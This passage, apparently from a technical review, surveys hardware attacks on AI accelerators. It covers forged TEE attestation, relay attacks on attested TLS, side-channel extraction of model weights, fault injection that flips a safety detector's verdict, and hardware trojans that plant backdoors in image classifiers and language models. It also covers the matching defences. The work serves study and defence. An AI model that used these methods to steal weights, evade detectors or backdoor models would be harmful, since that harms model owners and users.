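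Chuang and colleagues accept that the makers have always said this, but reply that many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust whoever operates the machine. Some networks accept any computer in the world that can present a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to keep working because, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. Duddu and colleagues say that KNOX's guarantees would hold once manufacturers have defended against bus attacks, but that may never happen for current chips.

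The same gap weakens the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for weights on a customer's own servers, where the customer can open the case and attach an interposer. A contract and a locked room may still deter most customers, but attestation alone cannot stop a customer willing to attack the hardware.

A key stolen from any accepted machine can sign a false report, so guarding one's own servers is not enough. The broker must also check which machine it is dealing with and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure, or checking that the machine is in a trusted cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes one way to check the cloud, in which a separate security chip in the server signs a second report showing that the machine belongs to a particular provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a similar proof of which organisation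 holds the machine.

Such proofs restore some trust in the reports, but only by requiring the customer to trust the operator again. *Proof of Cloud* justifies this by arguing that a provider would damage its reputation if it attacked its own data centre. This argument is reasonable for a large cloud company, but it is little help to the owner of a roadside camera.

### Relay attacks on attested connections

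A valid report from a well-guarded machine can still mislead a user who is connected to a different machine. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally proves a server's identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which several products include in the handshake, the first exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that two such protocols replace the usual proof of identity instead of adding to it. The user learns that the right software is running, but not whose server it is running on. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the connection to another machine, possibly one whose hardware they have tampered with.

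In a relay attack, the attacker's machine passes the user's challenge to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's report as its own. The user then sends secrets to the attacker, or accepts a false verdict that seems to come from an attested detector. According to *CVE-2026-33697*, CERT CVE's record of the flaw in a product called Cocos AI, the attacker first has to extract the TEE's temporary private key for the connection. A software bug or poor random numbers could expose the key, so the attacker doesn't need physical access.

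Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used an automated proof tool to test seven ways of tying a report to the handshake and found that all seven allowed relay attacks. They told the first vendor in October 2025, and the flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. The flaw became widely known in July, when SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) listed Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both vulnerable.

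They recommend sending the report after the handshake and including a value derived from the secret the two sides now share. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the user and the TEE, each with a different secret, so the genuine TEE's report does not match the user's connection. Privasys, another affected company, moved to this approach in September. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library.

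The seriousness of the flaw is disputed. Anjuna, which sells a different design, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that one way of linking reports to connections has failed, not confidential computing as a whole. This seems right, since the attack doesn't forge signatures or break the TEE's isolation. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw has a higher severity score than known attacks on the hardware. That comparison is weak evidence because two of those hardware attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score.

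## Attacks on the chip itself: leaked weights, induced faults and altered circuits

Encrypted memory and attestation do not protect weights while the chip is computing with them. An attacker may recover the weights by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, or disturb the chip so that it produces wrong outputs even though the weights are intact. Someone who helps design or manufacture the chip can also add a circuit that changes its outputs.

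### How radiation reveals a weight

A register holds one number while the chip works on it. When a new number replaces the old one, the chip draws a little current for each bit that changes, and the current produces a pulse of radiation. While the chip computes a layer, its registers hold running sums, so the number of changed bits depends on the weights and the inputs.

An attacker who knows the inputs can use this to test guesses about a weight. Suppose a register starts at zero and receives the product of the weight and an input. The table gives the product and the number of bits that change for three guesses.

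| Input | If the weight is 5 | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15, 4 bits | 9, 2 bits | 18, 2 bits |
| 5 | 25, 3 bits | 15, 4 bits | 30, 4 bits |
| 11 | 55, 5 bits | 33, 2 bits | 66, 2 bits |

If the radiation is strongest for input 11 and weakest for input 5, the weight is probably 5. Weights 3 and 6 are harder to tell apart, because doubling a positive number only shifts its bits. Each measurement is noisy, so the attacker records many runs with different inputs, calculates how well each guess correlates with the recordings (traces), and keeps the best guess. Knowing that weight lets the attacker predict the running sum and attack the next weight.

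Parallel hardware makes this attack much harder. If m units work on unrelated numbers and radiate equally, the correlation between one unit's activity and the total signal is 1/√m. The number of traces needed is proportional to the inverse square of that correlation, and therefore to m. With 1,000 units, the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many traces as with one.

Much of the research avoids this difficulty by studying hardware that does one operation at a time, although most current accelerators are parallel. Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of model theft through hardware, *SoK* (not the Rowhammer survey of that name), finds that 64% of published attacks and defences concern such one-at-a-time hardware.

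### Weights recovered from GPUs

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its electromagnetic radiation. They attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe between capacitors near the chip. They used a second board of the same type, running a model with known weights, to learn when each weight affects the signal.

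On the older board, the Jetson Nano, the researchers extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters. The parameters were 16-bit numbers, and extracting some of them required up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took ten days, aligning them took another day or two, and computing each weight then took six minutes.

On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, the team extracted 316 parameters from one layer of a model with one-byte weights. This took fewer traces but more computation, because the GPU multiplies four one-byte weights at once and adds the products. An attacker must therefore guess all four together, trying about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. In the first layer, the attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This is much harder in later layers, whose inputs come from the layers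 before. The team also lacked the computing power to extract the 32-bit biases, which are the easiest part of such a model to damage with bit flips.

Horvath and colleagues could not extract a complete model either, though they think a well-funded company or state could. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need about 20 years to extract the 1.73 million weights in the running example's classifier, and 100 machines would need about 72 days. One machine could extract the smallest detector Yun and colleagues tested in ten months, and 100 machines could do it in three days. A small detector therefore saves memory but is easier to steal. These estimates assume the attack works as well in deep layers as in the first two.

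In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the matrix circuits that modern GPUs use for most neural-network arithmetic. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. The researchers added up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results, which turned some of the noise from parallel work into signal. They recovered all 288 one-byte weights in the first layer of a small test network.

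*Kraken* contrasts this with the "millions" of traces that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA needed that many mainly for 16-bit weights. For one-byte weights, it needed 300,000 on average. *Kraken* gives its own average as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, so the improvement is at most about threefold, although its target was faster and more parallel than BarraCUDA's. Combining measurements from three moments when the GPU used the same weight helped more, and in one example the attackers found the right value after about 10,000 traces.

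In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with a pane of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, and it also carried a faint trace of the weights. After 2 million recordings, they tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices, assuming that they already knew seven neighbouring weights. Out of 5,106 candidates, the right value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They say that exploiting this is not yet practical and that metal shielding would prevent it.

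### Structure without weights

Attackers can also try to recover a network's structure, such as the type and size of each layer. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices, without knowing how the chip works inside. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic radiation while it ran an unknown model, then identified the model's layers in order. For each layer, they ran many candidates on the same chip and kept the one whose signal matched best. Because the method works layer by layer, the attacker does not need to have seen a similar network before.

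The method identified the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy in tests on MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, but it did not recover any weights. The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the device, which a locked product may not allow. NC State, where the researchers work, says they reported the vulnerability to Google.

A company is more likely to have designed its own detector than its own classifier, so TPUXtract may reveal more about the detector. An attacker also needs the structure to extract weights with BarraCUDA and to find vulnerable numbers in memory with CoarseHammer.

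| Attack | Chip | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters in one layer |
| *Kraken* | Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano | 288 weights, all of one layer |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, from one metre | Weak evidence about single weights |
| *TPUXtract* | Edge TPU | Structure only |

Most attacks on other accelerators have also recovered only some of the weights. Kurian and colleagues review one that recovered the weights of the first two layers from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, and another that recovered a few one-bit weights from an Intel device. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that another attack, NNLeak, extracted full models from accelerators. *Guess My Weight* (2026) studies the use of power measurements to recover a single 32-bit weight.

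Radiation from a chip can reveal a user's data as well as the model. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from the Edge TPU. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) presents an attack that recovers the text a language model generates on a small device.

Attackers learn less from timing on most accelerators because, as Lee and colleagues explain, the circuits usually take a fixed number of clock cycles whatever the data. Chips that save time by skipping zeros are an exception. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* cites an attack that predicted a classifier's answer from the time saved. The sparse successor to DNNGuard also skips zeros, so its designers would need to check for this leak.

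### What an attacker gains from part of a detector

The adaptive attack that usually beat the running example's classifier and detector used all the weights of both models, because it follows gradients through the whole network. None of the measured thefts from GPUs obtained enough to run this attack.

Stealing part of a model is more useful to an attacker if the rest is public. Developers often adapt a published model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker then needs to steal only the additional weights. A detector made this way would be a much easier target than one trained from scratch. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector starts as a copy of the classifier, but training can change any of its weights, so an attacker who has the classifier cannot simply take the detector's missing weights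 from it.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret number into random parts. Suppose the weight is 5, the input is 3 and the chip draws the random number 41. It replaces 5 with the two parts 41 and −36 and multiplies each by 3, which gives 123 and −108. These add up to the correct product, 15, without the chip multiplying by 5 directly. The next run uses a new random number, so neither part correlates with the weight.

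Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. The function after each layer is a bigger problem. To replace negative values with zero, the chip needs special circuits that detect whether a sum is negative without adding its parts together. Masking can increase a chip's area as much as fivefold. An attacker can still combine the signals from the two parts, but this takes many more traces.

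Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in each run without changing the numbers, so the same moment in two traces no longer corresponds to the same weight. Ganesan (2024), in *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware*, shows that shuffling in software can leak the order it is meant to hide. Choosing a random position requires a division, and on a simple processor the time and power for a division depend on the numbers, so an attacker can read the order from the trace and undo the shuffling. In his tests, software shuffling also made inference up to 271 times slower.

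His design, FARO, moves the shuffling into a small circuit inside the processor. On an Arm M0+, a low-power microcontroller core, it adds 2.46% to the chip's area, 3.28% to its power use and 0.56% to its running time. Unlike earlier shuffling circuits, which required the number of items to be a power of two, FARO handles any number, which suits the irregular sizes of neural-network layers. *PermuteV* (2025) presents a similar idea for a RISC-V processor, tested on an FPGA.

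Randomizing the order of the weights gives much less protection than Ganesan claims, because an attacker can ignore the order. Ganesan argues that the attacker would need a trace for every possible order. A neuron with 64 weights has 64!, or about 10^89, orders, and recording them at 1,000 a second would take 4 × 10^78 years. But any given weight still comes first in one run out of 64, so the correlation at that moment falls to about 1/64 of its former value, and the attacker needs about 64², or 4,096, times as many traces. If 1,000 traces were enough before, 4.1 million would be enough now, and recording them at the same rate would take a little over an hour. Adding up the signal from all 64 positions reduces the number of traces further.

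Shuffling more operations together makes the attack much slower. If the processor also shuffled 100 neurons, the weight could be in any of 6,400 positions, and by the same estimate the attacker would need 474 days. That is a worthwhile delay for an overhead below 4%, but a determined attacker could still succeed.

### Protecting a chip that nobody can redesign

Horvath and colleagues suggest masking and shuffling for GPUs too. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *No TPU Left Behind*, arguing that shuffling depends on doing operations one after another and that masking needs circuits that existing chips lack. The Edge TPU cannot run an "if" statement.

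They instead train several different versions of each layer's weights that work in any combination. In each inference, the chip uses one version of each layer at random. It cannot choose a version directly, so it computes all of them, multiplies the unwanted results by zero and adds everything up.

They measured the leak with a t-test, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as evidence of a leak. In a small network for handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's score from 312 to 101. If the score reflects how easy an attack is, the attacker would need about ten times as many traces to attack that layer. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because much of its signal comes from the input.

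With eight versions trained to be much further apart, most of the second layer's scores stayed below 4.5, and the first layer's highest score was 42. These results look better than they are because they come from 20,000 traces, while the earlier ones came from 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so 42 corresponds to about 94 at 100,000 traces.

Inference took between 2.6 and 5.6 times as long, while accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Protecting only the first two layers of EfficientNet still made it 3.2 times slower, which may be too slow for a vehicle camera. A metal case around the device would add no delay, but it would stop only measurements taken from a distance, since someone who owns the device can open it.

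### Faults that leave the weights intact

A digital chip works in steps of equal length. At 500 MHz, each step lasts 2 billionths of a second, and the chip stores the result at the end whether or not the circuit has finished computing it. A sudden dip in the supply voltage slows the logic gates and can make the chip store an unfinished result. A disturbance in the clock signal can do the same by making one step too short.

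When a chip adds 1 to 127, the binary number 01111111 should become 10000000. In a simple adder, the carry has to pass through the seven lower bits before it reaches the top one. If the chip stores the unfinished result just before the carry arrives, it gets 00000000, which is 0 instead of 128. The top bits often settle last, so this kind of fault tends to cause large errors.

According to Lee and colleagues, disturbing a microprocessor's clock can also make it skip an instruction, and precise electromagnetic pulses or lasers can flip bits inside a chip. Kate's work on the GA100 showed that a voltage disturbance can make even a data-centre GPU misread its settings. An attacker can disturb a device's power supply on a workbench, without the laboratory that a laser requires.

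Such a fault leaves the stored weights unchanged, so their authentication tags remain valid, a recomputed hash still matches, and the next picture gets the right answer. A test input reveals the fault only if the attacker happens to disturb the test.

One wrong multiplication result usually does not change a classifier's answer, for the same reasons that most flips in one-byte weights do no harm. The final steps are much more fragile. Producing the detector's score, comparing it with the threshold and sending the blocking signal take only a few instructions, and an error in any of them can let an adversarial picture through. The attacker has to disturb the chip at the right moment, but can practise on their own device and, if the system allows it, try again.

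### Neighbours on a shared FPGA

An FPGA can hold circuits from several customers at once. The provider can give each customer a separate area and block all connections between them, but the circuits still share one power supply. If one customer's circuit suddenly draws a lot of current, the voltage drops across the chip, which can cause timing errors in a neighbour's classifier. An attacker can do this without physical access to the chip if they have permission to load a circuit onto it. Lee and colleagues cite several demonstrations of this attack on accelerators.

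The shared power supply can also leak information, because a circuit like the voltage sensor in UniGuard can record how much power a neighbouring circuit uses. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* cites an attack on cloud FPGAs that used such measurements to steal another customer's input data.

A provider can look for circuits that seem designed to draw or measure current, and reject them before they run. This catches known designs, but an ordinary-looking circuit can also draw a lot of current if its owner gives it a heavy workload. Renting out the whole FPGA to one customer at a time removes the risk from other customers' circuits, and the customer can run both the classifier and the detector on it. This costs more because small jobs leave much of the chip unused.

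### Sensors and repeated computation

A chip can detect disturbances with a timing sensor, which is a copy of the slowest part of the circuit, made slightly slower still. When the voltage drops or a clock step is too short, the copy fails first, and the chip can discard the result before the real circuit makes a mistake. The sensor needs very little space, but the designer has to set its sensitivity so that small voltage dips from ordinary changes in workload don't stop the chip.

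A single sensor may also miss a laser or a narrow electromagnetic pulse aimed at another part of the chip. In the UniGuard tests, a sensor's readings depended strongly on its position. A large accelerator therefore needs sensors in many places, especially around the circuits that produce the final decision.

The other main defence is to run the calculation twice and compare the results. Suppose an attacker's disturbance causes the desired error once in 100 attempts. If the two runs are independent, both will contain the error only once in 10,000 attempts, and when only one does, the results usually disagree. But an attacker who can time one disturbance exactly may be able to repeat it in the second run. Adding random delays or running the steps in a different order the second time makes this harder.

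Repeating every computation doubles the work of both models. The checksums described earlier detect most arithmetic errors in the matrix products, which make up nearly all of that work, with far less computation. The final steps take little computation, so the chip can repeat them in full. For example, it could run Ptolemy's small random forest three times and take a majority vote in well under a millisecond.

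The designer should also store the verdict as a 32-bit value instead of a single bit, with one particular pattern meaning "accept" and every other pattern meaning "block". One flipped bit then cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance, and a fault that skips the instruction that writes the "accept" pattern leaves the verdict at "block".

### Backdoors inside the accelerator

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, then gives the answer the attacker wants. Attackers usually hide the backdoor in the weights, so defenders inspect the weight file. Three studies show that part or all of a backdoor can be in the chip instead.

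In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put the whole backdoor in the chip by adding a hardware trojan to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier is small, with about 43,000 weights, and the trojan replaces 30 of them (0.069%) inside the accelerator. With a trigger covering 6.25% of the picture, the classifier reliably read a stop sign as "right of way". The added circuit made the accelerator 0.24% larger and no slower.

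The weight file never changes, so its signature and hash remain valid. An accelerator's maker usually does not know at design time which model a customer will run, so the trojan does nothing until the attacker loads the replacement weights into a device already in use. This requires someone in the supply chain to add the circuit, and someone to get access to the car or camera later and copy its model. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations.

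They say that defences which look for unusual values inside the classifier also fail, because the backdoor exists only in the accelerator. This is true if the defender examines the model on another machine. A detector that reads values from the compromised accelerator, as Yun and colleagues' does, might still notice the effect of 30 changed weights. But the accelerator also runs the detector, so the trojan could replace some of the detector's weights as well.

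HAMLOCK, an attack on image classifiers, divides the backdoor between the weights and the chip. The altered weights detect the trigger, and the altered chip then changes the classifier's answer. The altered model behaves normally on a trustworthy chip, so testing the weights there does not reveal the backdoor.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended HAMLOCK to language models in November. The attacker is a supplier who adapts a customer's model to a custom accelerator and so can alter both. In tests on three models and three tasks, the backdoor worked up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt. It hardly changed the models' ordinary performance and added a negligible amount of circuitry.

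In another version, the model generates the trigger while it answers. This attack had a success rate of up to 99.9% in tests that made the model refuse to answer. The user's prompt contains nothing unusual, so a detector that screens only prompts would miss the attack. A detector that checks the replies could still catch harmful text if it runs on hardware the supplier did not alter.

The backdoor evaded the common methods the team tried for inspecting models, although they had not tuned it to evade any of them. It also evaded tools that search a chip's design code for trojans. These tests did not include physical measurements of a chip.

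### Looking for a trojan

The most direct way to check for altered circuits is to inspect the silicon. A laboratory can remove a chip's layers, photograph each one and reconstruct the circuit. Lee and colleagues cite work that recovered an entire design this way. The process destroys the chip, so an owner can examine only a sample, which could miss the altered chips if the factory changed only some of those it delivered.

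The inspector also needs a reference to compare the result with. If a factory added the trojan, comparing the chip with the designer's layout reveals it. If the designer or the seller of a circuit block added it, the layout contains the trojan too, and no clean chip exists. The party that added the trojan would then be responsible for formal verification, which proves that a circuit meets its specification. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the only option left is to work out what each part of the circuit does, which they describe as difficult in itself.

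Measuring power or radiation does not damage the chip, but it also requires a clean chip for comparison. A trojan that makes up 0.24% of the circuit and is mostly inactive would probably be hard to distinguish from normal variation between chips. Such measurements need special equipment and access to the device, so Amgain and colleagues leave them to future research.

Monitoring the chip while it runs can catch a trojan when it acts, however the trojan is built. The monitor must not depend on the suspect chip, so counters that the same supplier built into the accelerator are weak evidence. The owner-configured FPGA block in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* is a better place for the monitor, unless the factory has altered that block too.

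Slalom's secret random checks might work better, because a trusted processor uses the genuine weights to verify every matrix product. An accelerator that had replaced 30 weights would return wrong products and fail the check, often even when the trigger is absent. HAMLOCK's altered answers should fail it too. Nobody appears to have tried this against either trojan, and the trusted processor must come from a supplier that the attacker does not control.

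An owner can also run the same model on chips from two companies and compare the answers. If only one chip has a backdoor, the answers should differ when the backdoor acts. Comparing a random sample of inputs takes less hardware but would probably miss a rare trigger, so a safety-critical system would have to compare every input. The comparison is simple for an image classifier because small rounding differences between chips rarely change the class. With a language model, those differences can make two unaltered chips generate different text, so the second chip would have to process the first chip's text and compare the probability of each token. The comparison could miss a backdoor if both companies bought the same altered circuit block from a third.

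None of the three trojan studies measured how well such a comparison works. If the detector needs only the picture and the predicted class, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's does, the owner could get some of the same benefit by running it on another company's chip, because a single altered accelerator could not then change both the classifier's output and the detector's.
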